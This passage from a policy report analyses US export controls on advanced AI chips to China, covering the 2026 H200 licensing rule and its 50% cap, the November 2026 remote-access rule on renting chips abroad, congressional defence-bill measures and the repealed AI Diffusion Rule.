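
### The 50% cap

BIS also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers have received for use in the United States. Law firms' paraphrases differ on an important point, whether the cap applies to each product or to all of a company's AI chips together. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* could be read to mean that the comparison is with AI chips in general. Baker McKenzie reads the cap as a limit on each product.

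The text of the rule supports Baker McKenzie. It compares exports with American shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", and it identifies a commodity by its specifications, including TPP, memory bandwidth and power consumption. The count is in TPP and runs from the first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application:

**TPP of a product exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP of the same product shipped to US customers**

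Suppose American customers have bought 1 million H200s. Their combined TPP is 1,000,000 × 15,831, or about 15.8 billion, so exports may reach 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s. Because every unit of a product has the same TPP, the cap is half the number of chips American customers have bought.

The cap would be far looser if it applied across products. Suppose the same customers have also bought 2 million B200s, with a combined TPP of 72 billion. The American total would then be 87.8 billion, and half of that would cover almost 2.8 million H200s. Nvidia could use its domestic Blackwell sales to justify more than five times as many H200 exports.

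Even the stricter version allows large exports. US sales from before the rule count when the cap is calculated, so an exporter could ship many chips immediately. AMD's chips have their own cap, and there is no limit on the total compute that China may import. But a chip that no American customer has bought has a cap of zero, which ends the practice of designing chips for China alone. The cap on an older product also stops growing once American customers move to its successor.

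### Supply, testing and customer checks

The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that chip factories will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to certify honestly when capacity is short, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes. BIS asks only about factories that make processors, although high-bandwidth memory is also scarce, so a memory shortage would matter under the rule only if it delayed American orders.

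Before each shipment is exported, an independent laboratory must test all or a sample of its chips in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It checks that the chips' TPP, memory and links to other chips do not exceed the figures in the license application. This should stop anyone from sending Blackwell chips to China labeled as H200s, but the laboratory has no role in what happens to the chips afterwards.

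The rules on customers are supposed to deal with that. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS must receive the names of any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places, or who have a parent company there. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to transfer models trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this promise could stop a company such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes open-weight models, from releasing a model trained on licensed H200s.

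Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely verify the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it does not commit to inspections. An exporter in California has few ways to find out whether a data centre in Inner Mongolia has lent some of its machines to a military laboratory.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so the seller has to bring them to America and test them there before sending them to China. On the day BIS published the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips, exempting those that support the American supply chain. ArentFox Schiff suggests that one reason for this route is that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for considering licence applications. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. An import duty on chips that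 are only passing through may avoid both problems.

### For denial and for sales

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that Chinese companies have good engineers, money and electricity but cannot make enough of the chips themselves. If compute determines how quickly these companies can train and improve models, then withholding chips protects the American lead. It also keeps Chinese military planners, code-breakers and hackers from using them. Feith adds that Chinese companies with more American chips could build better models and cloud services and compete with American ones in other countries, so a larger market share for Nvidia could reduce that of Microsoft or OpenAI.

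Those who favour sales argue that they support economic security because Chinese revenue pays for research in the United States. Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff. Supporters also argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology, because Chinese programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to learn Huawei's, and Huawei loses customers whose revenue and feedback would help it improve. In July 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales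 to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The two sides disagree mainly about what Chinese buyers and chipmakers would do without American chips. If Beijing will reserve a market for Huawei in any case, American sales add to China's compute without making China more dependent on the US. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes and is short of chipmaking machines and memory, denying China American chips does little to help Huawei grow. The case for sales is strongest if Huawei has spare capacity and Beijing lets companies buy whatever they like, but neither has clearly been true in 2026.

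### What China bought

Sales began slowly. Feith testified that China had received no H200s as of April. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". American licences had little to do with the delay. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes a growing group of licensed buyers. Three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, which suggests that the case-by-case review was not very thorough.

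Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. It began to admit some chips in August, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* lists ByteDance and Tencent as recipients. By then China was issuing its own import licences case by case (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them.

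Nvidia nevertheless sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

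Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter and forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next one without any sales of data centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A lack of Chinese customers is not making a company in this position cut research. Huang has put the potential Chinese market at $50 billion a year, or about 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. That would be a serious loss in a downturn, but other buyers are now taking nearly everything Nvidia can make.

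The claim about dependence has some support. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H200s as soon as Beijing relaxed its limits, even though the chip was two years old. But Beijing decided how many they could have. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than continue to rely on better ones from Nvidia. A government that rations a foreign product to protect a domestic one, as China does as part of its wider policy of self-reliance, is unlikely to become dependent on it. Chips also keep working after they are sold, so Washington's leverage comes from future deliveries and software support, and Beijing can prepare for losing both.

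### Whether the controls slow China

Smugglers have supplied far more chips than licensed exporters have. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 licensed H200s, roughly an eighth of that median. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

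Chinese firms could also get around the controls legally by renting American chips in other countries. Until BIS issued a clarification on 31 May 2026, their foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy Blackwell servers too. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, though it does not describe the evidence. If this is right, the controls have made the best chips more expensive and scarcer for Chinese firms but have not stopped those firms from using them.

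The controls look more successful when judged by the chips China can make. Feith says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Measured by 8-bit performance, the 80,000 or so H200s that China bought in one quarter equal roughly 35,000 B300s. One quarter of restricted sales may therefore have given China between a fifth and just over half as much compute as Huawei is expected to make all year. This is the best evidence for the view that selling H200s significantly weakens the effort to deny China compute, even if the sales are trivial for Nvidia.

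The equipment controls probably explain much of Huawei's difficulty, because its Chinese manufacturers have to make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. Critics reply that controls encourage China to develop its own tools, and Rhodium Group's figures on the rapid growth of Chinese toolmakers are consistent with this. Feith answers that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable controls. His examples show that China pursues self-sufficiency whether or not the US restricts exports, but not that it would have developed chipmaking tools as fast, or that its chipmakers would have bought as many Chinese tools, if foreign ones had remained freely available.

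Feith also treats Chinese complaints about compute shortages, and efforts to smuggle chips, as signs that the controls work. These do show that the controls hurt Chinese companies, and there is good evidence that the controls have limited Chinese compute. The evidence that they have slowed the progress of Chinese models is weak. Chinese models have not fallen further behind American ones, even though the gap in data centres has widened. Without the controls, Chinese models might have caught up, or they might be about where they are now.

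### Military buyers

The Chinese military has wanted American chips for a long time. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu (2022), in *Silicon Twist*, examined thousands of the military's purchasing records and found that American companies had designed most of the chips it ordered. The records predate the October 2022 controls, so they show demand but not the controls' effect. In Senate testimony, Feith cited a more recent Reuters finding that two Chinese universities with close links to the military had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted chips. Both universities were already on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

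These cases suggest that a ban on sales to military users is difficult to enforce when they buy through intermediaries, especially if a laboratory needs only a few dozen servers. The cases do not show how the buyers used the chips. A military university may use a server to design weapons, teach students or forecast the weather, and procurement records rarely include the purpose. No public evidence shows how much American chips have improved Chinese weapons, or how much the controls have held back their development.

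Feith's own examples of AI in war include Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on bombers deep inside Russia. Drones like these do not need a frontier model or a large data centre. Much of the software that guides a drone or identifies a tank in a photograph runs on chips that perform far below any American export limit.

### The objection to compute thresholds

Gupta and Reddie (2026) object more generally that compute thresholds miss much of the AI that armed forces can turn into weapons, and that governments bargain over the thresholds as part of industrial policy. If they are right, limits such as a TPP of 21,000 are less militarily precise than they look, and governments adjust them for commercial reasons.

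A defender of thresholds can accept much of the first point. Nobody can stop China from obtaining processors good enough for a drone, and trying would mean controlling most modern electronics. The thresholds are for systems that need a great deal of compute. Feith's example is Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful cyber capabilities, and he expects comparable developments in biology. A country with more large data centres can also run more copies of a model at once, which matters if it wants to search thousands of computer networks for flaws. On this view, a threshold that doesn't keep drone processors out of China can still be useful because it limits how many AI assistants Chinese hackers can run. But this view also means that governments should not claim that chip controls deny China military AI in general.

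The second point is harder to answer, because recent US policy provides several examples. The administration allowed sales of the H20 chip and then the H200 in return for a share of the proceeds. In 2025, it introduced a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, then shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. A government may sometimes be right to trade a control for something more valuable, such as a reliable supply of rare earths. But companies and allies cannot plan around a security limit that may be open to negotiation, and allies may wonder why their own firms should give up Chinese sales. A reasonable remedy is to put the most important limits into law, so that two presidents cannot change them through a deal alone.

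### Congress and the defence bill

Congress has been moving in that direction but has not finished. In 2025, the Senate passed the GAIN Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Lawmakers left it out of that year's final defence bill, but the H200 rule's supply conditions keep its main idea, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), which carries a statement from the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks.

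In 2026, supporters of tighter controls attached three more bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That summer, the House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's, in both cases mainly because of the war in Iran, not the chip controls (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

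The chip measures gained support in the autumn after news reports that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang, who resigned in November, told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed to be added to the bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Opponents include the former congressman Todd Tiahrt, who argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for leaving them out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

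Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe the text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December. It contains:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months;
- the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their chips in order to detect smuggling;
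- a weaker version of the MATCH Act, which would still prohibit the use of US technology in several important chipmaking tools that suppliers may currently sell to China.

The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House had not voted on the bill when the two reporters wrote, so it was not law.

The Overwatch Act would still allow sales of the H200. WBIW describes it as turning the January rule into law, with some additions. Before approving licences for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. It could not issue blanket approvals. Exporters already make similar certifications to BIS, but the Act would make an official answerable to Congress for the claims.

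The ban on Blackwell chips would be firmer than anything in the January rule, because no president could lift it alone during those 18 months. But it could lapse in mid-2028. Nvidia is already shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, and by then Blackwell may be as old as the H200 was when Trump agreed to allow its sale. Congress would then have to choose between renewing a fixed limit and returning to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

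## Renting AI chips abroad: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

Export controls on chips apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Norway and use them over the internet. BIS had accepted this since January 2009, when it advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

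Since November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, wherever the company itself is. In 2025, the Biden administration moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce, leaving it unclear whether the requirement still applied. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS stated that the requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies, but it let legitimate data centre operators go on using the chips they already had. After the guidance, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore clearly needed a licence to buy a Blackwell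 server, but it could still rent one from a Singaporean company.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented AI chips abroad on a large scale. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, and the British company Nscale for chips in a Norwegian data centre. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document identified Spring only as a significant customer.

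### Why the rule came in November 2026

Congress had been trying to close the gap. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. By August, the administration was weighing its own limits, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026).

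The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, made the matter urgent. US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal under the older rules. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) sets out what the authorities have confirmed. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through it on their way to Malaysia. None of this establishes that the chips reached China, and on 16 November the Commerce and Justice Departments still referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

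Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that a new rule could help the department answer its critics.

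The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content, since the rule mainly restricts a rental business that was legal.

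### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, BIS writes "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", but the rule covers the same kinds of chips. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

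BIS did not declare cloud computing an export. It instead attached a condition to the chips, so that anyone who exports them, or transfers them abroad, has to consider who will use them. The main requirement works like this:

1. The goods must be advanced AI chips, or servers containing them. High-bandwidth memory sold separately does not count.
2. They must be for a data centre that serves a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary would count as Chinese.
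3. The data centre must give such companies "significant" compute, meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.
4. The use must be something other than a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for online shoppers. BIS considers these systems less threatening.
5. If the supplier has "knowledge" of all this, it needs a licence, and BIS decides each application case by case.

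In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects exporters, data centres and chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also covers servers built abroad. For many goods, US controls do not apply to a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of it, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exception does not apply here.

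Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips between connected buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a single system. This provision matters because AI clusters with more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single sites, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and rents them to a Chinese laboratory two years later, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export.

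Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS separately requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement applies whoever the final user is, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary, in which case the exporter has to file reports. It addresses the kind of smuggling that officials suspect in the Megaspeed case. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter export controls. And it has made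 it harder for Chinese chip designers and those in the five countries to have advanced processors made at foreign factories without a licence.

The rule works through controls on exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a data centre in Texas that rents chips to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by giving BIS authority over the access itself. It would also strengthen the agency's legal position. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

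### How much compute is "significant"?

Measured in H100s, the threshold is:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 chips**

The limit is equivalent to only 333 B200s. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have been more generous to small orders, exempting shipments of up to roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents to many countries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

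| Amount of compute | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s or 333 B200s | 12 million | 1 |
| Small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule (1,700 H100s) | 27 million | 2.2 |
| Cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 (2,048 H800s) | 32 million | 2.7 |
| ByteDance's rental in Norway (2,000 B200s) | 72 million | 6 |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |

The threshold is less than 1% of a frontier training cluster, and even less if the cluster uses Blackwell chips. Garcia Herrero (2026) argues in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. A Chinese carmaker that rents 800 H100s to train driving software needs a licence just as Moonshot does, although BIS justifies the rule by the danger of advanced models.

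A practical reason for a low threshold is that DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster only 2.7 times the limit, which a threshold set at the scale of American frontier clusters would have missed. Even the actual limit would not have prevented that training run, because DeepSeek could have done the same work on 758 chips of the same speed in about 2.7 times as long. A company could also rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It could not easily combine them to train one large model, but it could use them to answer users' queries or run many smaller experiments.

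### How much Chinese laboratories depend on rented chips

Nobody has published a reliable total for the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Garcia Herrero finds that these companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, where they can get the latest American chips that are scarce at home. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the most specific evidence that they depend on this compute. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

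In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely" to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot would have needed a licence to buy the servers, but not simply to rent time on someone else's. The later report supports the claim that Moonshot relies on foreign compute but does not show that the company bought restricted servers.

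Moonshot's estimate, which comes from anonymous sources, is a worst case, because BIS may grant some licences and Moonshot may find other chips. If each new model were still as close to the frontier as before, doubling the interval between releases from six months to twelve would add only three months to the average age of Moonshot's best model. Moonshot would fall further behind if it also had to train smaller models.

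Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. They have trailed by three to fourteen months since 2023, so a nine-month gap would still be within that range.

It will be hard to tell how much of any delay is due to the rule, because American companies are also getting better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese company Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the model was late partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on compute could delay it into 2027. Z.ai has since released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models about three or four times as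 large. Better design may make up for some of the lost compute.

### Can the United States enforce it?

A data centre is easier to find than a smuggled chip because it stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and has an operator who keeps customer records. But its customers can change in minutes, and BIS needs to know who they really are. The operator may deal with a reseller, which rents to a shell company working for a Chinese laboratory. A careful supplier could trace the ownership of Nscale's customer, a ByteDance subsidiary, but someone trying to hide a Chinese connection could use a company with no Chinese shareholders.

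The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to police. ByteDance could train TikTok's video recommendations and a language model on the same chips, and a host that cannot see its customer's software would struggle to tell which one the customer is training. BIS could require detailed usage records as a condition of a licence, but customers would resist showing them to the host, let alone to a foreign government.

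Nvidia itself had begun to limit the trade. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a quota under which the company's overseas partners had to reserve 51% for non-Chinese customers. It also puts the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. High prices are a sign that the chips are scarce, but they also make it more profitable to get around the controls.

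There is also a strategic argument for allowing some rentals. The United States cannot easily take back an H200 after it reaches China, but it can press a host in Malaysia to cut off a tenant during a crisis, and the host's records could show what the tenant was doing. However, a tenant can copy a model trained on rented chips out of the data centre, and cutting off the tenant later will not recover the model. Rentals are therefore riskier for training models than for running them, but the rule applies the same threshold to both.

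In making the military case for the rule, BIS warns that advanced models could help foreign forces develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It does not estimate how much Chinese military work depends on rented chips, and a military would have good reason to keep secret data off a commercial server in Johor, Malaysia. The more plausible danger is that a civilian laboratory trains a capable model abroad and the military then uses it at home.

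The rule is also hard to reconcile with the January policy of licensing H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed to mixed signals in February, when Congress wanted to restrict cloud access while the administration was reopening sales. Since then, American licences have reportedly allowed Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, while a host abroad needs a licence to rent them the equivalent of 758 H200s. A defender of the rule could reply that buying and renting now both require the US government's permission, and that the rented chips were often Blackwells, which the administration does not allow China to buy.

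### Who bears the cost

Southeast Asian hosts are likely to lose business first. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*), and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. The Malaysian authorities have advised operators not to serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). Singapore promised only to study the details (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

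For these governments, the rule is an economic security problem. A foreign agency can now decide whether a Malaysian company may rent out machines it owns in Malaysia. The exemption for American companies adds to the grievance, because an American cloud provider can bring chips into Johor on easier terms than a local competitor. The US government is asking the region to give up Chinese customers and is also making it more dependent on American customers.

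Asian data centres are already looking for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), and may be able to find them. The price of renting a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. This is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, although a few weeks of prices cannot rule out other causes. If American developers take over the capacity, the hosts will lose less, and the American lead in compute will grow by more than the compute China loses.

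American cloud companies lose revenue too, because their data centres abroad also need a licence to serve large Chinese customers. Demand is strong enough that they can probably replace it. The greater commercial risk is that foreign buyers conclude Washington can change the restrictions on American chips at any time, and look for another supplier.

Chinese chipmakers hope to be that supplier, and the rule gives Chinese laboratories more reason to buy from them. Z.ai, which the US had already blacklisted, has built a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to a report cited in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). If those chips are as energy-efficient as Huawei's, the whole site would provide about as much computing as 400 megawatts of Nvidia hardware, well above what the remote-access rule lets a Chinese company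 rent without a licence. Yet the rule may delay Z.ai's next model, which suggests that even this company needs American chips. Chinese factories cannot quickly replace them, so the rule will probably leave Chinese laboratories with less compute in 2027, even if it later increases Huawei's sales.

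## Compute for allies and partners: the AI Diffusion Rule and the American AI Exports Program

The controls on China do not settle how much American compute other countries should get, or on what terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of licences and quotas. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. It now promotes American AI abroad through an export programme and negotiates separate chip deals with governments, especially in the Gulf.

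### Quotas for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) introduced the rule a week before President Biden left office. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but the terms would depend on where the buyer and its parent company were headquartered.

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
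| Close allies | 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No quota |
| Middle tier | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national quota, with exceptions |
| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | A presumption of denial |

The quotas covered 2025 to 2027, and shipments counted from the day the rule took effect, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Each middle-tier country's basic quota was 790 million TPP, which in H100s comes to:

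**790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 chips**

There were several ways to get more:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count.
- A government that brought its export controls into line with American ones could double its quota to about 100,000 H100s.
- A company from a middle-tier country that met American security standards could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years.
- American and allied cloud companies that met the standards could build outside the quotas. An American one had to keep at least half of its AI compute at home and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

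Most of these exceptions rewarded a government or company for accepting American security rules, so the quota was as much a bargaining tool as a limit.

The rule also covered models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exemption for open-weight models. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so sending weights abroad can transfer more capability than sending chips. The requirement did not cover using a model to answer foreign users' questions.

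The two limits were closer together than they look. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in training, or roughly 4 × 10^14. With a whole national quota of 50,000 H100s, reaching the threshold for closed models would take:

**10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days**

A middle-tier country that pooled its entire quota could therefore have trained a model as large as those whose export the rule controlled. But it would have had few chips left to run the model, and it would have fallen behind as American companies built clusters several times the size of its own.

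### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The tiers split the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle. Poland, a NATO ally that buys many of its weapons from the United States, was in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia. Two European commissioners objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Nvidia argued that rationing would send customers to Chinese suppliers.

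Few of the middle-tier allies were close to having 50,000 H100s, so the quotas would not have hurt them much at first. Their better argument was that a company later choosing where to build a large European data centre would have had a reason to prefer Germany to Poland. Being publicly ranked below one's neighbours also matters in an alliance, regardless of the quotas' practical effect.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement came amid protests from industry and allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain.

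BIS explains in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it kept enforcing older licence requirements. These applied to embargoed countries and some others, including those on a list of missile-technology concerns, which included the UAE and its neighbours. A Polish or Malaysian company could therefore import AI chips without a licence, unless it had a Chinese parent. A company in Abu Dhabi still needed one, which gave the Gulf governments a strong reason to negotiate.

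The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally repealed the quotas and the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

Country tiers have partly survived the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of Europe can buy chips freely. Sales to most Gulf buyers require licences, as do sales to the five countries that BIS considers likely to divert chips, and China faces the tightest limits. But there are no published quotas for the countries in between. The Biden administration limited how much compute American companies could put abroad, while the Trump administration exempts them from some of its licence requirements.

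### Selling the "full stack"

The case for promoting AI exports is compatible with keeping export controls. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed "strategic promotion" as a third pillar of US policy, alongside strengthening the domestic industry and keeping key resources from China. The US government would finance data centres abroad, train people to use AI, and sign trade agreements that favoured American suppliers while enforcing strong security standards.

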